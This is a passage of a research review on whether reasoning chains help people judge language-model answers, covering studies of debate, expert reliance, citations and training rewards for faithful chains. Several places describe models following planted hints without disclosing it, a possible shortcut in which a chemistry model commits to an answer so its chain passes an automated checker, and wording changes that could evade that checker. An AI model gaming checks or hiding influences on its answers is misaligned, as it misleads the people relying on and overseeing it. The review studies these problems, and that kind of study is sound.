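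Two studies of fact-checking and answer-checking also suggest that people need something to compare an explanation with. In a fact-checking study from the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim. Of these participants, 64% opened both passages every time, and only three people never opened any. Explanations did not make participants rely more on wrong answers, and some participants used the evidence to recognise that a persuasive explanation was misleading.

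*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared several aids for checking AI answers, including a PDF and an explanation by a language model. People with the explanation accepted more answers and were worse at detecting errors. They did not rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the other aids, but they had more trust in the AI that produced the answers.

### Arguments on both sides

An explanation that argues only for the model's answer leaves the reader to think of objections. A two-sided explanation, which also gives the case against the answer, could help, but the results are less decisive than Palod and colleagues suggest. In their study, people shown the two-sided explanation and people shown the raw chain judged the same share of answers correctly, but those shown the chain accepted about seven percentage points more of both the right answers and the wrong ones.

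If these differences are real, which kind of text is better depends on how serious each mistake is. A chemist about to spend a month on a synthesis might be willing to reject seven more good plans to avoid seven more bad ones. If a test takes five minutes, it makes more sense to accept more of the good ideas and use the test to rule out any bad ones accepted with them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Its five experiments included 507 non-experts. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange about them and chose again. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended a different statement over three rounds. In the comparison condition, a single copy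 answered questions and argued for one statement, which was true half the time.

Accuracy rose from 41.3%, somewhat worse than guessing, to 57.6%, somewhat better, after a debate. With a single advocate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started low partly because the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic.

The first change is statistically significant and the second is not, but showing that debate works better than a single advocate requires comparing the two groups directly. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other. After the exchange, the groups differed by 8.9 points, with a standard error of nearly 8 points. This result is promising for debate, but no more conclusive than the results for the exam questions.

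The participants' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right here than in the visual puzzles. Carro and colleagues pooled the results of the debate experiment and one in which people went on to discuss their answers, and found that 61.3% of judgments after a debate were correct. Judgments made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were correct 75.0% of the time, but only about a quarter met that threshold. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used contested claims about COVID-19, human judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate.

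### Knowledge that the model lacks

A scientist often knows things that nobody has written down. A chemist may remember that a bottle of solvent has been open since spring, or that a similar reaction turned to tar last year. A model that predicts a high yield cannot take this into account, so the chemist should give its prediction less weight. But a detailed reasoning chain about functional groups could distract the chemist from what they remember.

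Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this kind of situation with 752 people in an online hiring task. Participants decided whether to hire invented candidates, using ten past decisions as a guide. For the first 20 candidates, both they and the AI saw scores for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a score for how well the candidate's personality fitted the job, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. This score counted more than either of the others in the formula that determined the right decision.

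Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. One group saw a message that the AI was thinking instead of its reasoning. The other groups saw either a brief or an extensive version of the reasoning.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, same information | Agreement with AI, extra information | Gain in accuracy from extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
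| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People sensibly agreed with the AI less when they had information it lacked. But those who saw its reasoning still followed its recommendations more often, by about four points, and the extra information improved their accuracy less, by two or three points. These effects are modest, but the study is large enough to distinguish them from chance. A short version of the reasoning increased agreement about as much as a long one.

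Part of the three-point reduction in the gain comes from a higher starting point. Chen and colleagues measured the gain from the first 20 candidates to the next 20, and report that reasoning made people slightly more accurate on the first 20, when relying on the AI was a good idea. Only the rest of the reduction comes from people making poorer use of the personality score, so they did not end up three points less accurate.

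The text was also more one-sided than a typical raw chain. The researchers used a language model to streamline Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. The extensive version contained three arguments for the same recommendation, and the brief version contained only the first. A raw chain that hesitated or considered the opposite decision might have been less persuasive.

Hiring invented candidates differs from laboratory work in other ways too. The extra information was a score from 1 to 5, which participants had just practised using. A chemist's memory of last year's reaction is much vaguer, and may be easier to set aside when a fluent argument contradicts it. But a chemist can also tell the model about the old solvent and ask again, or run the reaction on a small scale. The participants could do neither, and nobody told them whether their decisions were right. The experiment therefore supports the concern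 about unrecorded knowledge, but the effect in a laboratory could be much larger or smaller.

### Which flaws people notice

If people use a chain to judge an answer, a flawed chain should make them doubt the answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 people, each of whom read one chain about a moral question that came with a picture. Some chains were sound. In the others, the researchers removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the model's verdict and how willing they would be to trust the model with similar questions.

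| Chain | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Since 15.5% of readers reported an error in a sound chain, some of the detections were probably false alarms. Compared with sound chains, readers reported errors about 54 percentage points more often for contradictions, 51 points more often for invented details, and only 24 points more often for missing steps. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common error in chains from six models. This is a concern for medicine, where long answers from language models more often omit information than invent it.

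Readers who missed an error rated the flawed chain 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust on average, nearly the same as others rated a sound one. Those who noticed the error gave average ratings of 3.30 and 1.99. The difference does not prove that noticing the error lowered their trust, because people who already disagreed with the verdict may have looked harder for a flaw.

The researchers also varied the tone of the chains, using words like "might" and "perhaps" in some and phrases like "without doubt" in others. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include the sound chains, because their average is close to the average of all four rows in the table and well below that of the three flawed types. Some of the decline could therefore be a drop in false alarms,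 which would mean that confident wording made readers less critical of sound chains as well as flawed ones.

The study offers little direct evidence on whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, since people can reasonably disagree about a moral verdict. An invented detail in a picture is also easier to spot than an invented amide. The researchers asked outright whether the reasoning contained an error, which gave participants an advantage over ordinary readers.

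Without such a prompt, users may question answers less often. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations. Users visibly questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and received a relevant reply. They may have checked some of the other answers elsewhere. Where the record included a reasoning chain, users in one collection leaned towards disputing the answer, while users in the other leaned towards asking for support. The analysis did not establish which answers were right, so it cannot show whether the chains helped.

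People also have trouble seeing which parts of a chain influenced the rest. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions about chains for simple arithmetic problems. For each question, participants chose which of four earlier sentences would change a later target sentence if removed. The researchers had found the right answer by removing each of the four and letting the model continue. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

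Levy and colleagues' measure of influence is strict, however, and partly reflects wording. In one example, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without it, the model wrote about what it should find first instead of stating the length of a sprint. A reader could miss that connection and still follow the arithmetic. The result is therefore a reason not to read a chain as an account of the model's computation, but it does not show that people cannot use a chain to check an answer.

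### Diagrams and step-by-step displays

Long chains are tiring to read, and several teams have tried to make them easier to follow. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 university students each reviewed ten solutions to school mathematics problems, presented in one of four formats. They tried to identify the wrong solutions and the step where each went wrong.

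| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The first column is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. The formats may have made students better at spotting errors or just more willing to report them. The second column is better evidence, since being more willing to reject solutions would not help a student name the faulty step.

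The interactive formats also added a summary of the problem and matching colours for each quantity, so the layout of the reasoning may not explain all of their advantage. The experiment shows that some ways of presenting a chain are easier to check than others, but it can't show how much seeing a chain helps, because Zhou and colleagues had no group that saw the answer without any reasoning. The paper also prints the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake.

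*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested two displays that group a raw chain into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the result. Eighteen people used both displays and the plain text, with a different problem for each format. They wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with the displays, and reported a significantly lower workload with one of them. But 16 or 17 of the 18 judged the answer's correctness accurately in every format, because the problems were easy. The study therefore could not show whether understanding the chain's structure better helps people judge answers to harder problems.

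Diagrams help with some tasks but not others. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared text with diagrams of the same arguments in an experiment with 204 people, and found that people preferred whichever format left them worse at judging when to trust the AI. For verbal problems, diagrams made people's trust match the AI's correctness more closely, especially on hard questions, but people found them more demanding and less satisfying than text. For visual problems, diagrams made the match worse, but people found them more engaging and helpful.

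## Does expertise protect scientists and doctors from a convincing wrong chain?

Expertise could help readers spot a wrong chain or make them more likely to believe it. A chemist who knows that an amide needs a nitrogen atom can catch a false claim that a student would miss, and a doctor who has already made a diagnosis can compare the model's argument with it. But a chain full of correct terminology may be most convincing to people who understand the terms, because it resembles an argument they might have made themselves.

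An experiment can separate these effects by showing experts the same answers with and without the reasoning. Most studies of experts vary something else, usually whether the model's advice is right or whether the experts get any advice. Such studies show how well experts resist wrong advice, but not whether seeing the reasoning makes that easier or harder.

### Experience and training against wrong advice

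Experience gives some protection, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

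| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many of the misleading cases right as the inexperienced ones, but their accuracy still fell by 37 points. The suggestions came without any reasoning, so the experiment varied only the advice.

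Doctors who know about the weaknesses of language models are also vulnerable. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

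The doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases where they appeared, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

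This trial also varied only the advice, making some of it wrong. All the doctors had taken the course, so it may have helped them without fully protecting them.

### Radiologists with short and long explanations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the reasoning shown to 101 radiologists in the United States, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz, based on a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation.

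Radiologists with the step-by-step explanation were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI and 7.2 points higher than with the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors to "identify and correct potential errors".

However, the results for right and wrong advice do not support that explanation. Spitzer and colleagues report how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's, split by whether its explanation was correct. Pooling their percentages gives:

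| Form of the output | GPT-4's diagnoses that were right | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 88.9% | 28.3% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 92.4% | 30.4% |

The radiologists followed right diagnoses more often than wrong ones, by 60.6 points with the short answer and 62.0 points with the steps. The steps therefore made almost no difference to how well they told right answers from wrong ones, and both groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often.

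Most of the gain in accuracy came from GPT-4 itself, which was right about one more case when it wrote out the steps. If GPT-4 is right in a share $p$ of cases and radiologists follow a share $a$ of its right diagnoses, they reach the right diagnosis by following it in a share $pa$ of cases:

$$\text{steps: } 0.80 \times 0.924 = 0.739, \qquad \text{short answer: } 0.75 \times 0.889 = 0.667.$$

The 7.2-point difference accounts for the whole reported advantage. About 4.4 of those points come from the extra case that GPT-4 got right and the other 2.8 from radiologists following its right diagnoses slightly more often, so none come from radiologists correcting its errors better.

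When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy in a statistical model, the steps still had a significant advantage. But the advantage was not significant in the cases where GPT-4's output was equally right or wrong in every form. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out many of the cases where the AI could have made a difference.

The radiologists also did not seem to penalise flawed explanations. In the step-by-step group, they followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation contained errors and 90.8% of the time when it did not. This suggests that they judged the diagnosis more by their own knowledge of the case than by the quality of the argument.

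The list of five diagnoses was the least helpful form. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it 63.3% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80.0% if it was incorrect. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list discourages doctors from considering diagnoses that are not on it. The comparison between the list and the steps is rough, because GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list and only four with the steps, and some of the extra mistakes may have been more plausible. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that seeing several possibilities makes a doctor more critical of the first one.

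None of the groups read a raw reasoning chain. In the published example, the step-by-step explanation names the diagnosis in its first sentence and then gives reasons for it. The short answer goes through the scan findings before giving a diagnosis, although the abstract describes it as having no explanation. The experiment therefore compared explanations of about 190 words with ones of about 60.

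*AI Consilium* (2026) reports an experiment that used visual explanations rather than reasoning chains. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI advice, which lowered their diagnostic accuracy, and the explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Experts may find a source easier to check than an argument because they can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Of these, 43 had finished their specialist training, 20 of them at least ten years earlier.

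Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer from CORA. CORA searches guidelines and a textbook, then uses a language model to answer from the passages it finds. It showed the doctors the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted, but no reasoning. The doctors had to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could keep or change their own.

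The doctors' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. It improved for 37 of the 46 doctors and fell for one. Across all 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the corrections may have come from thinking again. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by always copying its answer.

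The important cases for reliance are those in which one side was right and the other wrong. The doctors switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where only CORA was right (64.3%). They abandoned their own answer in 17 of the 48 cases where only they were right (35.4%). Their behaviour depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
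|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: abandoned own answer | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

Checking the citations gave the doctors some useful information, since in these disagreements they found a supportive citation for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing that the answer is correct, yet once the doctors had found a supportive citation, they usually gave up their own answer, even when it was right.

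Chanda and colleagues argue that displaying citations made wrong answers look well supported. Their study cannot establish this, because every doctor saw the citations. The doctors also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already inclined to accept it may have judged its sources more generously. The rate of 15 in 23 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 47% to 83%. In ordinary use, doctors might check less carefully, since nobody would make them rate every passage first.

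This study tested the effect of advice with citations, but it did not vary how the advice appeared. The doctors' improvement in accuracy could therefore have come from CORA's answers alone.

In a trial reported in *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), Carl and colleagues asked 30 urologists to assess advice on treating urological cancers from ChatGPT and UroBot, a system that shows previews of the guideline text it cites. The two systems differed in their advice as well as their sources. Over ten rounds of cases, UroBot scored 73% for the correctness of its recommendations, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. For how easily the urologists could verify the sources, UroBot scored 84% and ChatGPT 35%.

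The urologists consistently preferred UroBot and trusted it more. That was reasonable, because its recommendations were better and 28% of ChatGPT's citations were out of date or did not exist. But they were rating the systems, not deciding how to treat a patient, and the trial did not show them the same recommendation with and without sources. The trial therefore cannot establish whether a good citation would persuade a urologist to accept a bad recommendation, as seems to have happened with some of CORA's answers.

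### How doctors judge a model's reasoning

Doctors who discuss a model's reasoning tend to care most about whether the diagnosis is right. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 11 doctors who were reviewing analyses of patient cases by other doctors and by six general language models. They wanted to see how the analyst had reached the diagnosis, and whether its questions to the patient followed a plan or looked like guesswork. But one doctor said that "if the diagnosis is wrong, even the clearest inquiry logic won't help".

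This priority makes sense for patient care, but it is less useful for reading a chain, because a doctor who consults a model usually does not know the right diagnosis. If doctors judge the reasoning by whether they agree with its conclusion, the reasoning gives them little independent evidence about that conclusion. Ratings of diagnostic accuracy and of the soundness of the reasoning correlated at 0.76 in this study, so they may partly reflect the same judgement, like the jury's scores in the Johannesburg study.

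Medical knowledge helps people avoid being misled by fluent writing, at least in short answers. Afolabi and colleagues asked five doctors and ten lay people to rate three models' answers to 30 questions from a public medical forum. Neither group knew which model had written which answer. The table shows average ratings out of 5.

| Model | Doctors: logical consistency | Doctors: medical accuracy | Doctors: completeness | Lay people: trustworthiness |
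|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.10 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.06 | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.02 | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.83 |

The doctors found the three models equally logical but not equally accurate or complete. The lay people trusted all three about the same and found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, although the doctors considered those answers the least accurate.

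Lay people's trust in ChatGPT's answers had a correlation of 0.50 with the doctors' ratings of logical consistency, but only 0.03 with their ratings of accuracy. This is consistent with people without medical knowledge judging an answer by how coherent it seemed. But the pattern was different for the other two models, and with 45 such correlations in the paper, a few striking ones could arise by chance.

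The two groups also answered different questions. Nobody asked the doctors how much they trusted the answers, or the lay people how accurate they thought the answers were. The doctors' ratings are also an imperfect standard because most of the five were still in training and they agreed with one another only moderately. The answers were short and had no reasoning chains, so the comparison shows that doctors can notice differences in medical content, but not that they can spot a false step in a long argument.

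### Scientists who check an answer against its sources

Researchers can become more sceptical without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that breaks a language model's answer into separate claims and links them to claims and evidence in scientific papers. It also flags unsupported claims in the answer and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. For comparison, participants used an interface with ordinary links to the source text.

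The results cover 26 scientists and research engineers at NASA, whose fields included chemistry, physics, materials science and aerospace. Eleven had doctorates, 13 had master's degrees, and 21 used language models at least weekly. They used each interface to improve a 300-word draft written by a language model. One draft compared four papers about Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against criticism.

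Average trust in the language model was 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary links and 3.68 with PaperTrail. The difference was statistically significant and of moderate size (Cohen's $d = 0.44$, which means a little under half a standard deviation). Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft each person kept:

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{words added, deleted or replaced}}{\text{words in the longer version}}.$$

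The count leaves out common words such as "the". Someone who replaced 40 of the 160 remaining words would have a reliance of 0.75. Average reliance was 0.73 with the ordinary links and 0.75 with PaperTrail, not a measurable difference.

With the ordinary links, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its draft (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, there was almost no correlation (0.06). A questionnaire about trust would therefore have been misleading about how these researchers used the text.

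Lack of time is a likely reason. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggested about 20 minutes for each task, the system was slow, and participants found PaperTrail harder to use than the ordinary links. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". More than half mentioned time pressure, which also occurs outside experiments.

The measure of reliance is also weak because it counts edits regardless of whether they were needed. A researcher who checked a sound paragraph and left it alone would appear to rely on the model as much as one who never read it. Changing a single number could correct a serious error and barely affect the score. The study therefore did not measure whether people relied on the model appropriately. With 26 participants, it could also easily have missed a small change in behaviour.

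The participants were experts in research but not in the subject of the drafts. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded anyone who knew the papers well, which made the task fairer but removed knowledge that might have helped an expert notice a mistake. The study varied the display of evidence for an answer, which makes it more relevant to reasoning chains than a study that varies only the advice. But a link to a paper lets a reader check a claim against a source outside the model, while a chain may offer only more of the model's own text.

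None of these studies had working chemists, biologists or physicists accept or reject a specialist model's answers with and without its chain. The chemists who rated ChemDFM-R's chains highly did not have to make such decisions. The results for doctors may not apply to chemists, because a chemist can check a claim about a functional group against a drawing of the molecule in seconds. However, checking every step of a 15-step synthesis could take an afternoon, and one wrong reagent can ruin the plan.

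## Can reasoning chains be made more reliable or easier to check?

Developers can train a model to make fewer false claims in its chain, and software can test some of the remaining claims. Making a chain faithful is harder. Training has made chains much more likely to mention the influence of planted hints, but only slightly more useful for predicting how a model will answer other questions.

### Rewarding right answers only when the chain is clean

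In their paper on Chem-R, Wang and colleagues warn that training on outcomes alone can produce flawed reasoning chains, "a critical risk in scientific applications". Yet their own reinforcement learning rewarded only accuracy. Li and colleagues produced Chem-R-Faithful by training the finished Chem-R further on 80,000 examples, with a process reward that also depended on the chain.

The reward for each response is

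$$r = 0.1\,F + 0.4\,c\,A + 0.4\left(1 - \frac{H}{100}\right) + 0.2\,G.$$

$F$ is for following the format and $A$ is for a right answer. The factor $c$ is 1 if the software finds no fabricated claim in the chain and 0 if it finds any, so a right answer earns nothing for accuracy after a fabrication. $H$ is an overall error score out of 100 for the chain and answer together. $G$ rewards the model for naming functional groups that are really there:

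$$G = 2 \times \frac{\min(v, 5)}{5} \times \frac{v}{v + f},$$

where $v$ is the number of verified groups and $f$ the number of fabricated ones. Without this term, the model could avoid false claims by making no claims at all. The cap of five limits what it can gain by listing every group it can find.

Take the invented chain that correctly names three groups in aspirin and adds an amide. If the task was to write aspirin from a caption and the model made no other mistakes, the rewards with and without the amide would be:

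| Part of the reward | Without the amide | With the amide |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Right answer | 0.40 | 0 |
| Low error score | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| True groups named | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| **Total** | **1.14** | **0.66** |

Chem-R's original reward did not score the reasoning chain, so both responses would have received the same reward. Under the new reward, credit for the answer depends on a clean chain. Without that condition, the amide would lower the reward by only 0.08 instead of 0.48.

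On 16,107 test prompts, the process reward cut the share of fabricated functional groups from 22.6% to 4.3%. Earlier training on chemistry and example chains had lowered this share from 34.7% in the original Llama model to 22.1%, and outcome rewards did not reduce it further.

The process reward did not measurably reduce accuracy. Depending on the type of task, 9% to 16% of the new model's chains contained a detected fabrication, compared with 35% of Chem-R's chains when it wrote molecules from captions.

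This was a single training run on one model, and Li and colleagues did not train Chem-R for the same extra time with outcome rewards alone. But the earlier training stage with outcome rewards had not reduced fabrication, so the new parts of the reward probably caused the reduction. It is unclear how much each part contributed.

Similar rewards have worked outside chemistry. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) penalised unsupported steps, which reduced made-up statements in several general models while maintaining or improving accuracy. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that outcome rewards made this problem worse in small models, even in chains that led to correct answers. Both papers describe their aim as faithfulness, but checking whether steps are supported is closer to testing groundedness.

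### Truer claims without a more faithful chain

After training with the process reward, Chem-R wrote its complete answer inside the chain in 22% of responses, up from 14%. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be a shortcut. The software accepts a claim about a functional group if the group is in the model's answer, even if that answer is the wrong molecule. A model can therefore satisfy the software by choosing a molecule first and then describing it. The description would be true of that molecule, but a chemist could wrongly conclude that the model had used it to find the answer.

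The shortcut cannot explain the whole improvement. When the task is to describe a molecule, the software checks claims only against the molecule in the question, so committing to an answer early does not improve the fabrication score. The average score still fell by at least 73% in all four groups of tasks, including this one. The model probably became better at recognising groups in a SMILES string, or at mentioning only the ones it was likely to get right.

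The intervention tests give a stronger reason not to equate more accurate claims with a more faithful chain. After the retraining, the claims were more accurate, but the answers depended even less on the functional-group names in the chain. A chemist can trust the new model's statements about a molecule more, but has no more reason to believe that those statements explain its answer.

The same software supplied the reward and the final score, which is another reason for caution. It detects only the wording on its list, so a model could lower its score by phrasing false claims differently. There is no evidence that Chem-R-Faithful does this, but chemists could check by marking every false statement in a sample of chains from before and after the retraining.

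### Do outcome rewards make chains less faithful?

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) cite a finding that outcome rewards reduce faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. The figure comes from *RFEval*, in which Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested 12 open models on 7,186 problems in subjects such as mathematics, programming and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. Han and colleagues put this argument at the start of the tested model's chain, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

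A model passed if its original chain and answer agreed, it gave a specific reason for any departure from the inserted flawed argument, and the insertion changed the position taken in the rest of its chain or in its answer. Models failed in about half of the cases.

To study the effect of training, Han and colleagues compared versions of two models with 7 billion parameters:

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
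|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Imitation of examples | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Outcome rewards | 58.7% | not tested |
| Imitation, then outcome rewards | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding outcome rewards after imitation lowered the score by 13.7 points for MiMo and 10.5 for Olmo. But MiMo's score hardly changed when it was trained with outcome rewards without imitation first. The drop was therefore found with one training sequence in two small general models, and may not occur in specialist chemistry models.

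The test also penalises some behaviour that a scientist might want. In most failures, the model's position changed without explanation, either somewhere after the insertion or between the chain and the answer. This confuses a reader, who sees an argument for one answer followed by a different answer. But a model that becomes better at recovering from errors may also do this more often. As the formula is written, even a model that openly identifies the planted mistake and returns to its original position fails, because its position ends up unchanged. Some of the drop could therefore reflect greater resistance to bad arguments.

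Basu and Chakraborty found what seems to be the opposite pattern. They deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. It changed in 74% to 88% of cases for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks, and in more than 90% of cases for two DeepSeek-R1 models on school mathematics. The rates for most general-purpose models were much lower, and the researchers conclude that reinforcement learning makes models use their reasoning.

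Basu and Chakraborty's comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion because it compares different models rather than versions of the same model. The two DeepSeek models learned by imitating the chains of the larger R1, not by reinforcement learning of their own. Basu and Chakraborty also classify Grok-4 as having had no such training partly because of how it behaved in their tests, which makes the argument circular. And since OpenAI hides o4-mini's raw chain, they could delete only steps in its visible response.

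The before-and-after comparison by Han and colleagues is better evidence about the effect of training. Both results could still be right, because a model may need every step of its own calculation and also abandon a planted argument with no mention of this in its reasoning chain.

Basu and Chakraborty propose rewarding a model when deleting a random step changes its answer. Their trial, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 problems, was too small to show much. They also offer a mathematical guarantee that training will preserve the model's dependence on its steps, but it only requires a quantity to stay above −0.05, and that quantity can never be negative. The reward also has a drawback for scientists. It would discourage a chain that checks its result in two independent ways, because deleting either check would leave the answer unchanged.

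### Training stated reasons to match behaviour

Another approach is to train the model by rewarding chains that help a reader predict its answers to related questions. For example, if a chain attributes aspirin's acidity to its carboxylic acid group, a reader would expect the model to answer no when asked whether aspirin's methyl ester is an acid. If the model answers yes, the chain was misleading, and training can make such chains less likely.

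Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a second language model to check the first model's reasoning chains. Their main tests add a hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion. The second model reads the resulting chain and predicts how the first would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain, for example to state that the hint influenced it, until the prediction is right or it has tried ten times. Training then makes the rewritten chain more likely and the original less likely. Training with these rewrites took about a fifth of the effort of reinforcement learning alone.

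The score has to reward chains that admit a hint's influence without rewarding chains that blame every answer on a hint. Hase and Potts therefore use

$$\sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers detected} \times \text{share of other answers cleared}}.$$

If the reader detects 30% of the answers influenced by the hint and correctly identifies 95% of the uninfluenced ones, the score is 53%. If the reader detects 85% and still correctly identifies 95% of the uninfluenced ones, the score is 90%. A model whose chains always attribute the answer to the hint scores zero, because the reader then correctly identifies none of the uninfluenced answers.

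On logic problems, the training raised this score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It also helped with types of hint that were not in the training data, but not with hints that argued against an option instead of for one. The training does not stop a model from following a hint, and the model may defer to the professor as much as before, as long as its chain reveals this.

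The gain was only 2 points for more general changes to a question, such as asking about a different substance or asking for the least instead of the most. A chemist would care more about these changes, because replacing aspirin with its methyl ester is one of them. Hase and Potts tested general-purpose models on two-option questions, so it is also unclear how well the method would work when the answer is a molecule.

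Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for consistency much more widely, including between how models describe themselves and how they behave. They warn that a model rewarded for consistency could earn the reward in useless ways, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they propose combining this reward with ordinary training for helpful answers.

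A reasoning chain can be consistent with a model's answers and still get the chemistry wrong. For example, a model might write that aspirin is an acid because it has a benzene ring, and then call every molecule with a benzene ring an acid. The chain would be faithful and would predict the model's behaviour, so a chemist could at least see the mistake and know where to expect it again.

### Checking claims against databases and chemical rules

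Diagrams and two-sided explanations can make an argument easier to judge, but the reader still has to check it. Other systems use software or databases to do part of the checking.

GeneAgent (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a system built on GPT-4. Given a set of genes that may act together, it names the biological process they share and explains its choice. It then splits this text into separate claims, such as that six particular genes take part in a certain signalling pathway, and checks them by looking up the genes in 18 databases. It labels each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted, revises the text, and checks it again.

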